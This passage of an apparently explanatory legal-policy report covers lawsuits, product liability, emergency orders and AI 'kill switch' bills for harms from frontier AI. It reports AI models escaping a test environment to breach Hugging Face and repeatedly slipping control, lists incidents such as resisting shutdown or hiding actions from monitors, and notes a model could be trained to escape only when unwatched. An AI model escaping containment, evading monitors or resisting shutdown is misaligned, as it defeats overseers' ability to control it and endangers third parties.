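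The companies argued, among other things, that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, and declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. The settlement may have spared the families years of litigation, but it meant no appeals court would decide in their cases whether a chatbot is a product.

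None of these families had to give Character Technologies 60 days to fix its app before suing, though the company made changes while the suits were pending. In November 2025 it stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Regulators were also putting pressure on the company, so the changes can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone.

OpenAI has contested a similar case, filed in San Francisco in August 2025 by the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denied causing his death and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the company's terms of use. The family has an advantage over many other plaintiffs because the conversations survive and a jury can read them. The jury would still have to decide whether he would have lived if the chatbot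 had answered differently.

### New rights in Europe and Congress

The EU is making such cases easier to bring. Its new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. A person injured by a defective product doesn't have to give the maker time to fix it before suing, or prove that the maker was careless.

The directive also deals with the difficulty of proving what went wrong inside a complicated system. If a claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or its connection to the injury when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, as long as the claimant shows that the defect or connection is likely. The company can try to rebut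 the presumption.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, property damage and the loss of personal data. A woman might have a claim if she becomes clinically depressed after an app makes a fake nude image of her, but she would need to use other law if she were humiliated without becoming ill. The directive may not help people harmed by a model whose weights were stolen before its release, because a maker isn't liable for a product it never placed on the market.

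A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn would let private individuals, as well as federal and state attorneys general, sue AI developers for defective design, failure to warn and similar faults. The RISE Act, by contrast, would let a developer avoid liability for some careless errors by publishing specified documents.

### The suit to halt frontier development

All these product-liability claims begin after someone has been hurt. Four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, tried to act earlier. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that on November 12, 2026, the nonprofits asked a San Francisco judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new AI models. Their complaint cites cyberattacks and other harmful acts by AI systems, and the companies' own warnings that the technology could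 one day destroy humanity.

The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint alleges five unlawful practices, including building superintelligence and letting AI systems recursively improve themselves. When the article appeared, no court had ruled on the claims and no defendant had responded.

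The Unfair Competition Law has no cure period, but the plaintiffs face two other obstacles. A private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the challenged practice. In 2023 the California Supreme Court held that an organization can meet this test by spending its resources to respond to a practice that threatens its mission, so the nonprofits may be able to sue before any catastrophe. The nonprofits must also show that the companies are doing something unlawful or unfair now. No California statute plainly bans the development of superintelligence, and the companies can argue that the legislature chose to regulate frontier models through SB 53 instead.

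The executives' warnings are awkward for the companies, but a general statement that AI could be catastrophic doesn't prove that a particular model will be. Executives may also stop warning the public if they expect their statements to be used as evidence in court.

An order this broad could prevent harm that no award of damages would repair. But it would also delay useful products, and a judge in San Francisco can't stop developers in China. A judge who took the claims seriously might prefer a narrower order, such as one barring the release of a specific model until the company had tested it.

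### Images, leaks and releases

Private suits work best for sexual images, because the woman in a fake picture knows that it shows her and, if Grok's account posted it publicly, can prove where it came from. Ashley St. Clair, a writer and the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, sued xAI in New York in January 2026 over sexualized images that Grok had made of her. xAI sued her in turn, arguing that its terms of service required her to sue in Texas. A court that sided with a victim could order the company to delete its copies, stop making more images of her and pay damages. It couldn't remove copies from strangers' phones, and most of the people in the January images will probably never sue. A class action could combine their claims, although finding them all would be difficult.

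Before a theft of model weights, hardly anyone outside the company can sue. A hospital may reasonably fear that criminals will use a stolen model to attack its computers, but every other hospital may reasonably fear the same thing. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court considered a credit bureau that had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Court allowed damages for the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to businesses. It denied damages to the other 6,332 for their misleading files, because a risk that hasn't come true doesn't by itself support a claim for damages in federal court. A serious and imminent risk can support an injunction, but the hospital would first need to know that the company's security was poor.

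Victims have to prove that the stolen model caused their loss. Suppose hackers break into 1,000 companies in the year after the theft, and experts agree that 700 of those break-ins would have happened anyway. The theft caused the other 300, but nobody can tell which ones. Each victim can show only a 30 percent chance that the theft was responsible, and a civil plaintiff usually needs more than 50 percent. All 1,000 victims could lose, and the developer would pay nothing for the 300 break-ins it helped cause. If only 400 would have happened anyway, each victim could show a 60 percent chance, so all 1,000 might win and the developer would pay for 400 break-ins it didn't cause.

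In the first case, the threat of lawsuits gives the developer no reason to spend more on security. Courts have sometimes relaxed the rule for similar problems. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women had become ill because their mothers took the drug DES during pregnancy, but they couldn't identify which company had made the pills. The California Supreme Court let them recover from each manufacturer according to its share of the market. A court could similarly make the developer pay 30 percent of each victim's loss. But everyone in *Sindell* agreed that the drug was DES, whereas a hacker may have used a different model or none at all. The developer could also blame the thief, although courts are less receptive to that argument when theft is exactly what the security should have prevented.

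An injunction can still help after a leak. A judge could order the developer to secure its other models, preserve its logs and tell software makers which flaws the stolen model is good at finding. If she acted quickly, she could also order known holders to delete their copies. These orders would not retrieve copies from unidentified holders.

Timing matters even more when a company publishes a model's weights. After publication, an injunction can only stop the company from distributing more copies. An injunction before publication could prevent the harm entirely, but plaintiffs would have to learn of the plan and persuade a judge that the danger was serious. The company might also claim a constitutional right to publish.

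American courts have faced a similar problem with nuclear secrets. In March 1979 the federal government persuaded a judge to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The injunction held until that September, when the government dropped the case after a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published a letter containing much of the same information.

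## Approval, recall and emergency orders

The federal government could stop *The Progressive* only because it learned of the article before the magazine went to press. A law can make this warning routine by requiring companies to get approval before they sell a product. It can also let officials recall a product after sale, or order a company to stop an activity that threatens serious harm. These powers are useful when the harm would be permanent, because officials can use them without first winning a penalty.

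### Approval before sale

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices by risk, from elastic bandages in the lowest class to artificial heart valves in the highest. Congress created this system in 1976, after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device sold without federal approval, injured thousands of women. To get premarket approval, which devices in the highest class generally need, a company must give FDA reasonable assurance that its device is safe and effective.

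The company usually tests the device on a limited number of patients first, and it needs FDA's permission to run a risky trial. It then submits the results with details of the design and manufacturing. FDA has 180 days to decide, but reviews often take longer because the count can pause while the company answers questions. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court cited an estimate that FDA spent 1,200 hours on an average application of this kind. It spent 20 hours on a typical device that reached the market by a shorter route for devices that closely resemble existing ones.

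When the FDA finds a fault, it writes to the company, which can then correct the fault. This is much like notice-and-cure enforcement, except that the device stays off the market until the company has finished. The delay keeps a bad device from hurting patients, though they may lose the benefit of a good one in the meantime.

Approval doesn't catch every fault. FDA approved Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis, a thin wire that connects a defibrillator to the heart, as a change to an earlier product and did not require a new trial in patients. The wires turned out to be prone to fracture, and Medtronic stopped selling them in October 2007. By then doctors had implanted about 268,000. Medtronic advised against routinely removing them, because the surgery could be more dangerous than leaving a working wire in place.

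Approval is especially useful for an open-weight model because it comes before the weights are released, which cannot be undone. A hosted model needs approval less because the developer can withdraw the model later, and a developer that changes its model every month would struggle to wait 180 days each time. Congress addressed a similar problem with medical software in 2022 by allowing FDA to approve a plan for future changes along with the device. For an image generator, an official could test the generator itself, since approving every image would be impossible. A tester who spent an afternoon asking Grok to undress people in photos would probably have found the problem before New Year's Eve.

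Unlike a heart valve, an AI model can cause harm while it is still in the laboratory. A thief can steal its weights before the developer sells anything, and the model can do damage during testing. In July 2026 lawmakers were reacting to an incident in which OpenAI models undergoing tests breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. A requirement for approval before sale wouldn't have applied to those tests.

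Senator Josh Hawley has proposed federal testing of the most advanced models. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), his bill would require the Department of Energy to set up a mandatory review program within 90 days and would fine companies at least $1 million a day for not complying. The bill went to a Senate committee in September 2025.

A review is much weaker if the reviewer can't stop a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a proposed framework because the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would evaluate models before release but couldn't block them. A developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as the center's capacity. By contrast, if FDA misses a deadline, a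 medical device stays off the market. Companies therefore have a reason to want a well-staffed FDA, whereas a developer under the proposed framework would benefit if the center were understaffed.

### Recall after sale

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees products such as toys, furniture and kitchen appliances. A company that learns that its product may have a dangerous defect must tell the commission within 24 hours, even if the government hasn't sent it a notice. If the company isn't sure, it can investigate first, normally for no more than 10 working days.

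Most recalls are voluntary. The commission's staff and the company agree on a refund, repair or replacement and announce it together. If the company stops sales and is ready to start the recall within 20 working days, the staff generally won't make a preliminary finding that the product is hazardous. To force a recall, the commission ordinarily has to hold a formal hearing, which can take years, though it can go straight to court over an imminent hazard.

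The commission can also warn the public. In April 2021 it told families with small children to stop using a Peloton treadmill that had pulled children underneath it, killing one. Peloton objected, but agreed to a recall less than three weeks later. In 2023 the company agreed to pay $19 million, partly because it hadn't reported the danger immediately.

Recalls correct few of the products that people already own. At a workshop in 2017, the commission presented figures for recalls in fiscal years 2013 to 2016. Companies had corrected about 65 percent of the recalled products, but this included unsold stock in warehouses and shops. Among products in consumers' hands, the rate was about 6 percent, though it was roughly 50 percent when companies could contact buyers directly. These figures somewhat understate the effect of recalls, since a dangerous toy that a parent throws away without asking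 for a refund isn't counted as corrected.

A low rate can mean more deaths after a recall. In April 2019, Fisher-Price recalled 4.7 million of its Rock 'n Play sloping infant sleepers after more than 30 babies had died in them. When the commission repeated the announcement in January 2023, it said at least eight more babies had reportedly died in the sleepers since the recall.

Car recalls work better because states register cars, so a carmaker can find most owners. A carmaker has five working days to report a safety defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). It must then write to owners, usually within 60 days, and offer a free remedy. In 2015 NHTSA said that, on average, owners left 25 percent of recalled vehicles unrepaired.

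A carmaker can reach more of its cars if it can update them remotely. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars over their Autopilot driver-assistance system, and corrected most of them by sending new software over the internet, so owners didn't have to visit a garage. A few months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction was good enough, because some cars had crashed after receiving it. An update can reach every car without making every car safe, and a developer that updates a hosted model may likewise send every customer a fix that doesn't work.

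| | Approval beforehand | Recall | Emergency order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Prevents a dangerous release, but slows updates | Can change or withdraw the model for every customer | Can stop the service within hours |
| Open-weight model | Prevents publication | Works only on holders who cooperate | Can stop publication, but can't retrieve copies |
| Fake image of a real person | Tests the generator, not each image | Removes copies that platforms can find | Stops new images, not those already saved |

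Recalls work on a hosted model because the developer controls the computers it runs on. With open weights, even the 75 percent compliance that carmakers achieve would do little good. If 10,000 people had downloaded a dangerous model and 7,500 deleted it, the other 2,500 could still copy it without limit. Each returned infant sleeper makes one baby safer, but the people who delete a model when asked are probably the least likely to misuse it.

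Recalling open weights would still help somewhat. A hospital that had built a product on the model would learn of the danger, and large hosting sites would probably stop offering copies. Removing a fake image works somewhat better, since it limits how many more people see it.

### Orders against imminent danger

Several American environmental laws let EPA act against an "imminent and substantial endangerment" to health or the environment. Under the hazardous-waste law, EPA can sue or issue an order without going to court first, if it has evidence that the waste "may present" such a danger. Citizens have a similar right to sue. Courts have generally held that the threat must be imminent but the injury can come later, so drums leaking above a town's well can qualify even if nobody would fall ill for years.

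A company may have to dig up waste even if it buried that waste legally in 1965, so there may be no violation to cure. EPA can also order whatever else is necessary to protect the public, such as bottled water for the people who used the well.

After the Limetree Bay refinery in the US Virgin Islands sprayed oil droplets over nearby homes, EPA used a similar power under the Clean Air Act in May 2021 to order it to stay closed for at least 60 days. The Texas AI act, by contrast, lets a company keep operating during the 60 days that the attorney general must wait before suing.

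Officials may not use such a power promptly. EPA's inspector general found that in June 2015 the agency had the authority and enough information to issue an emergency order over lead in the drinking water of Flint, Michigan. The agency did not issue one until January 2016, and people kept drinking the water in the meantime.

An AI regulator with a power like EPA's could suspend a hosted model or stop a developer from publishing weights. If weights were stolen, it could order the developer to help limit the damage. A judge could order this too, but the regulator would not first have to prove that the developer had been careless.

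### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, would give the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power to suspend or restrict a frontier developer's development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Because the power covers development and internal use, the Secretary could act before the model is sold.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. On a literal reading, the risk must exist now but the deaths could be a year away, as with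 the leaking drums. A developer could answer that this reading makes the word "imminent" almost redundant.

An app that makes fake nudes would never meet this test, no matter how many people it humiliated. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that the provisions with real force apply only to catastrophic risks. The bill's emergency power would therefore help with stolen model weights or dangerous capabilities, but rarely with fake images.

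The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, the Secretary must give the developer notice and an opportunity to cure and be heard, unless the imminence of the risk "forecloses" this. In that case, the Secretary must explain why in writing and offer the opportunity to cure promptly after the order takes effect.

This right to cure is much better suited to irreversible harm than Texas's. The bill doesn't fix the length of the cure period, so the Secretary could allow two days or two hours. If the danger is too close to wait for a cure, the model is suspended while the developer cures. The developer must remove the danger to cure, and doing so doesn't cancel a penalty for what it has already done.

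The Secretary can also issue an order even if no fix exists. The order must describe any corrective action that could remove the danger, but the bill expressly does not require that such an action exist. For example, if a hosted model can guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, the Secretary could suspend it even if the developer doesn't know how to prevent this. Under a statute that assumed every violation had a cure, the developer might argue that the state first had to tell it what to do.

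The bill is weaker against a developer that is about to publish weights. Suppose one announces that it will publish a dangerous model's weights in 30 days. The Secretary has time to give notice, so the exception for imminence may not apply. But the developer could respond to the notice by publishing that night, and a later order couldn't undo the release. The Secretary might argue that this possibility makes the risk imminent. It would be safer for Congress to forbid irreversible steps during the notice period, or to let the Secretary skip notice whenever the developer could make the danger permanent before an order took effect.

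The Secretary's powers are also not well suited to fixing poor security. The definition of catastrophic risk mentions how a developer stores a model, but the Secretary can suspend only the model's development, deployment or internal use. Stopping employees from using a model doesn't secure the server that stores it. The Secretary could, however, put pressure on the developer by prohibiting the model's use until the developer adopts specified security measures.

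Officials may also struggle to tell whether a cure has worked. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that a developer could respond to a model's escape attempts by training it not to want to escape, or by training it to try only when nobody is watching. Either would reduce the number of reports. Before lifting an order because reports had fallen, the Secretary would need tests that the model couldn't recognize as tests.

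### From the provisional order to a court

A provisional order takes effect when the Secretary serves it on the developer. The developer then has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to decide. The order lapses after 45 days, or 7 days after the decision if that comes sooner. If the developer asks on day 1, the Secretary must decide by day 31, and the order lapses by day 38 at the latest.

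The Secretary can replace the provisional order with a final one while the provisional order is in force. A final order requires a full written finding and lasts up to 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but must make a new finding from the facts at that point. Without a renewal, the two orders together can last at most 135 days. If the Secretary fails to decide after a hearing, there can be no final order, and the Secretary can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

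Violating an order carries a civil penalty of up to $10 million, and each day counts as a separate violation. The bill's largest class of developers starts at $5 billion in revenue over three years, or about $4.6 million a day, so the maximum daily penalty is more than twice the daily revenue of a company near that threshold. Someone who willfully violates an order can also go to prison for up to 10 years. If the government asks a court to enforce an order, it doesn't have to prove irreparable harm, which a plaintiff seeking an injunction usually must do.

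### Strangers who hold the weights

An emergency order would bind the developer, its affiliates and their successors. It would also bind anyone who knows about the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them in the conduct it restricts. Federal courts use similar language in injunctions, mainly to stop a defendant from getting someone else to do what the court has forbidden.

A stranger who downloaded the weights last month, or a thief who stole them, isn't acting in concert with the developer by running them at home. A hosting site is a closer case. If the developer uploaded the model to the site, and the site keeps distributing it after learning of the order, the government could argue that the site is helping with a deployment the order forbids. That argument would be weaker if the developer had already asked the site to remove the model and someone else had uploaded it again.

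The bill extends an order to modified versions of the model and, in most cases, to later models that learned substantially from it. A developer therefore can't avoid the order by making a small change and calling the result a new model. However, the bill doesn't clearly extend the order to anyone else. If a student fine-tunes the weights (trains them a little further), the order may cover her model without binding her.

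The Secretary might be able to issue her a separate order. Under the bill, the computing power of the original training run counts toward whether a modified model is a frontier model, so a company that fine-tuned a downloaded model might qualify as a frontier developer. A court might reject this reading, since the company didn't perform the original training. Someone who only runs the model wouldn't qualify. In every case, officials would first have to find the person, who might be in another country.

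Congress could extend the orders to anyone who knowingly runs or distributes the model. This would help against businesses and public websites, but enforcing it against thousands of people with copies on their own computers would require very intrusive searches. Suspending a release for two weeks, before any of those people had a copy, would be easier.

### The bill's progress and the "kill switch" alternative

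Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23, 2026. U.S. Congress records list it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which shares it with the science committee. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). As of mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

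U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a competing bill on the same day. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies that offer the most powerful hosted systems to be able to shut them down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| When officials can act | On an imminent catastrophic risk | After a serious incident outside testing |
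| Companies covered | Any that trained a model above a computing threshold | Those earning at least $500 million a year from a hosted system that cost over $100 million in computing power |
| Chance to cure first | Yes, unless the risk is too imminent | No |
| Time to object | 10 days to request a hearing | 48 hours to ask for reconsideration |
| Time for officials to reply | 30 days | 5 days, after which silence means no |
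| Highest daily penalty for disobeying | $10 million per violation | $20 million |

Under the kill switch bill, officials can usually act only after an incident, which seems a poor design for irreversible harm. But some incidents on the bill's list don't involve damage. Officials could act after a system interfered with an instruction to shut it down, hid what it was doing from a monitor, or gained access to its own weights. Such events may well come before any harm. Another type of incident requires at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage, so an order issued after it can only prevent further harm.

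The bill excludes anything that happens during structured testing. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* notes that a repeat of the Hugging Face breach therefore wouldn't seem to trigger the emergency power. This is odd, because supporters cite such breaches as a reason to pass the bill. In an August interview quoted in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu said advanced models were already hacking other companies without authorization. The exclusion makes sense for a simulated attack inside a sealed test, but not once the model has broken into a real company.

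The bill does little about open weights. It covers only companies that offer their technology through a hosted service or a similar mechanism, and shutting down that service does not affect downloaded copies. Homeland Security could widen the definitions by rule after considering how companies release their weights, but companies would still have no way to shut down downloaded copies if the department ordered them to.

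The bill does include a kind of cure period for minor violations and technical defects, where it is more suitable. These don't count as violations if the company corrects them within 30 days of discovering them. This would cover filing a slightly incomplete report but not ignoring a shutdown order.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

Even without either bill, the US government has already caused a developer to withdraw models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic couldn't check customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned on July 1 after a 19-day suspension.

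The withdrawal shows that a developer can recall a hosted model completely. It also shows that a restriction can affect many people it doesn't cover. Commerce hadn't barred Americans from using the models, but they lost access too. Section 8 would let the Secretary limit an order to certain people or uses, but a developer that can't tell which customers the order covers would again have to suspend access for all of them.

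Export controls offer a company less protection than section 8 would, because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary rules on agency procedure and court review. Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and a company could sue if an official used another route for that reason. But an administration could avoid this rule by giving a different reason, such as keeping a technology away from a foreign rival, and a judge would have to decide whether that was the real reason.

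### European powers

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model, such as the model behind a chatbot, to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission can also require safety measures if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. It has had the power to enforce these rules since August 2026, and can fine a provider that disobeys up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

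Before acting, the Commission may open a dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that would deal with the problem, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The Commission can therefore give a cooperative company a chance to cure, but it doesn't have to. The provider normally gets at least 10 working days to respond before a measure takes effect. In urgent cases, the Commission can act first and hear the provider afterward, much as Commerce could under section 8.

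The AI Act defines the recall of an AI system as a measure meant to get it returned, taken out of service or disabled. A provider can do this with a model on its own computers. If it has published the weights, it can only remove its download page and ask people to delete their copies.

Since December 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent, and AI systems that make child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine for violations is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Authorities can impose it without first offering a cure period.

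A ban suits an app whose ordinary use is harmful, because officials don't need to assess each new version or wait for a victim to complain. In the Dallas example, the app made 59,000 images between the notice and day 59, when it closed. A European authority could act against the same app as soon as it knew about it, although Ofcom's long investigation of X suggests it might not act that quickly. Even with the ban, someone who downloaded an open-weight image generator can run it at home.

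### Mistakes, politics and due process

A mistaken order can cause harm. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports concern about what would happen to businesses that depend on a model if the government shut it down. A hospital might lose a tool for reading scans, and some of the resulting harm to patients could also be permanent.

Suppose a 45-day suspension costs a developer and its customers $400 million in total. If the feared accident would do $1 billion of damage, the suspension is worthwhile only if it makes the accident at least 40 percentage points less likely. If the accident would do $20 billion of damage, a reduction of 2 points is enough. Officials will often be guessing at such numbers, so it helps to choose a cheaper order. Delaying only the publication of the model's weights, while customers continue to use the hosted version, might cost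 $10 million. That order would be worthwhile if it made the $1 billion accident at least 1 point less likely.

Both bills allow such limited orders. The kill switch bill requires the response to be proportionate to the incident. When Homeland Security writes the rules for shutdown systems, it must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and whether to require companies to be able to switch customers to a backup or an earlier version. A hospital with a backup could tolerate a mistaken shutdown much more easily.

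An administration could also use these powers to punish a company it disliked. Section 8 gives the final decision to the Secretary of Commerce, a political appointee. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, a new official responsible for the bill's technical rules, but doesn't need that official's agreement. A technical assessment is required only if the Secretary has published methods relevant to the finding, so a Secretary could avoid one by not publishing any.

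The bill relies on openness to limit abuse. Congress must receive each order within three days, and the Secretary must publish final orders, with redactions where necessary. But provisional orders don't have to be public, so customers might not know for 45 days why a model had disappeared. Requiring a short public notice would be an easy improvement. Congress could also require the Secretary to get a written technical opinion from the Under Secretary before any final order.

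Officials can favor a company by not acting against it. In 2023 the federal government sued Denka, the owner of a synthetic-rubber plant in Louisiana, under the Clean Air Act's endangerment power, alleging that the plant's emissions created an unacceptable cancer risk. A new administration dropped the case in March 2025. Under Section 8, neighbors, customers and state attorneys general cannot make a reluctant Secretary issue an order, so the section can't replace penalties and private suits.

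In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court allowed the city to seize and destroy poultry it believed was rotten without hearing the owner first. The Court reasoned that the owner could sue afterward, and that the public might eat the poultry if the city waited for a hearing. The FDA has a similar power over dangerous medical devices. It can order a company to stop distributing a device immediately, but must then offer a hearing within 10 days.

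Section 8 follows this approach but delays judicial review for longer. The Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chooses, conducts the hearing, although the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. Except for constitutional challenges to the law itself, no court can review a provisional order until a final order is issued. A developer could therefore lose 45 days of business without any judge examining the evidence. If the provisional order lapsed and no final order followed, the bill's wording suggests that no court would ever review the provisional order.

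This goes further than necessary. EPA's cleanup orders survived a constitutional challenge in *General Electric v. Jackson* (2010) partly because a company can refuse to comply and get a court hearing before it has to pay any penalty. For a model that might help kill thousands of people, that arrangement would be dangerous because the developer could keep running it during the litigation. But a judge could review a provisional order within a week while the suspension stayed in force. The kill switch bill comes closer to this, because a company can challenge an order in a federal appeals court without waiting for a second order.

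Neither bill would compensate a developer, or the hospitals and businesses that relied on its model, for a mistaken order. The government could probably afford to pay for a few weeks of lost business, and the prospect of paying might make officials check their evidence more carefully. That prospect might also make them hesitate when a thief was about to copy the weights, so any compensation should come from a general fund instead of the issuing office's budget.

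## Penalties, strict liability and money set aside in advance

If no official orders a developer to stop, the developer's main legal reason to be careful is what it might have to pay later. California, New York and Illinois have each set penalties for frontier developers, and none of the three states has to offer a cure period first. But the penalties are very small compared with the disasters their laws describe.

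### Three frontier laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It followed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. All three cover models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and put most duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

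Such a developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The text of SB 53, which the legal database AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the framework to describe, among other things, how the developer tests for catastrophic risks, responds to incidents and secures unreleased model weights. The law doesn't set a minimum level of security, so a developer that promises little in its framework can keep its promise with little effort.

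| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Highest penalty for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Highest penalty for each later violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
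| Right to cure | No | No | No |

New York's legislature cut the state's penalty caps from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million in an amendment that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York also has a penalty of $1,000 a day for a developer that fails to file a statement about its ownership and contacts, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has the same daily penalty.

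The reporting deadlines help less with stolen weights than they seem to. In all three laws, unauthorized access to a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A developer that discovers a theft doesn't have to report it under that provision until somebody is hurt, which may be months after the police had their best chance of finding the thief.

The Illinois audit could make more difference. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it has substantially complied with its duties on frameworks and transparency. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. But because the auditor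 checks compliance with the framework, a developer with a weak framework could still pass.

### Enforcement so far

California doesn't appear to have collected a penalty under SB 53 yet. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accuses OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times in 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). In May, OpenAI published a framework in which it promised to rate each new model in four categories of risk, including loss of control. It then released several models without publishing those ratings. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies, and it did publish evaluations under a different internal framework. The Midas Project replies that the other framework doesn't assess loss of control.

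If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI could publish the missing ratings within weeks. Under a rule like Texas's, that would probably count as a cure. California could still seek up to $1 million per violation. That gives developers a reason to do the assessment before release, when its results can still affect the decision.

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the July breach of Hugging Face, in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment, fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules. OpenAI disclosed the breach anyway and asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation.

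Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 16 he sued OpenAI under older law. The first page of the department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's law on public nuisances, which are activities that endanger or obstruct the public at large. The state alleges that hundreds of AI agents took part in the attack over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted the company. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

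*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he calls risky. OpenAI answers that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found, and that it has strengthened its safeguards since July. A judge may well give OpenAI credit for those improvements, but they don't end the case as a successful cure would have under the Texas AI act.

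### How far the caps go

In the earlier example of a $2 million security program, a penalty that applied only after a theft had to exceed $160 million to make a company pay for the program on time. The three frontier laws and the FRONTIER Act use the same thresholds for a catastrophic risk, including $1 billion in property damage.

| Law | Highest penalty per violation | Violations needed to exceed $160 million | Highest penalty as a share of $1 billion |
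|---|---|---|---|
| Texas AI act, "uncurable" violation | $200,000 | 801 | 0.02% |
| California | $1 million | 161 | 0.1% |
| New York and Illinois | $1 million, then $3 million | 55 | 0.3% |

This comparison slightly understates what the frontier laws can do, because they let a state penalize a company before anything has been stolen. If the state catches one violator in five each year and doesn't have to offer a chance to cure, a penalty of just over $10 million is enough in the example. The maximum penalty for one violation in California is still at most a tenth of that.

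An audit lowers the necessary penalty by making detection more likely. If an Illinois auditor would find the poor security nine times in ten, any penalty above about $2.2 million would make the program worthwhile. The $1 million cap on a first violation is too low, but the $3 million cap on later violations is high enough. This works only if the developer's framework promised the program.

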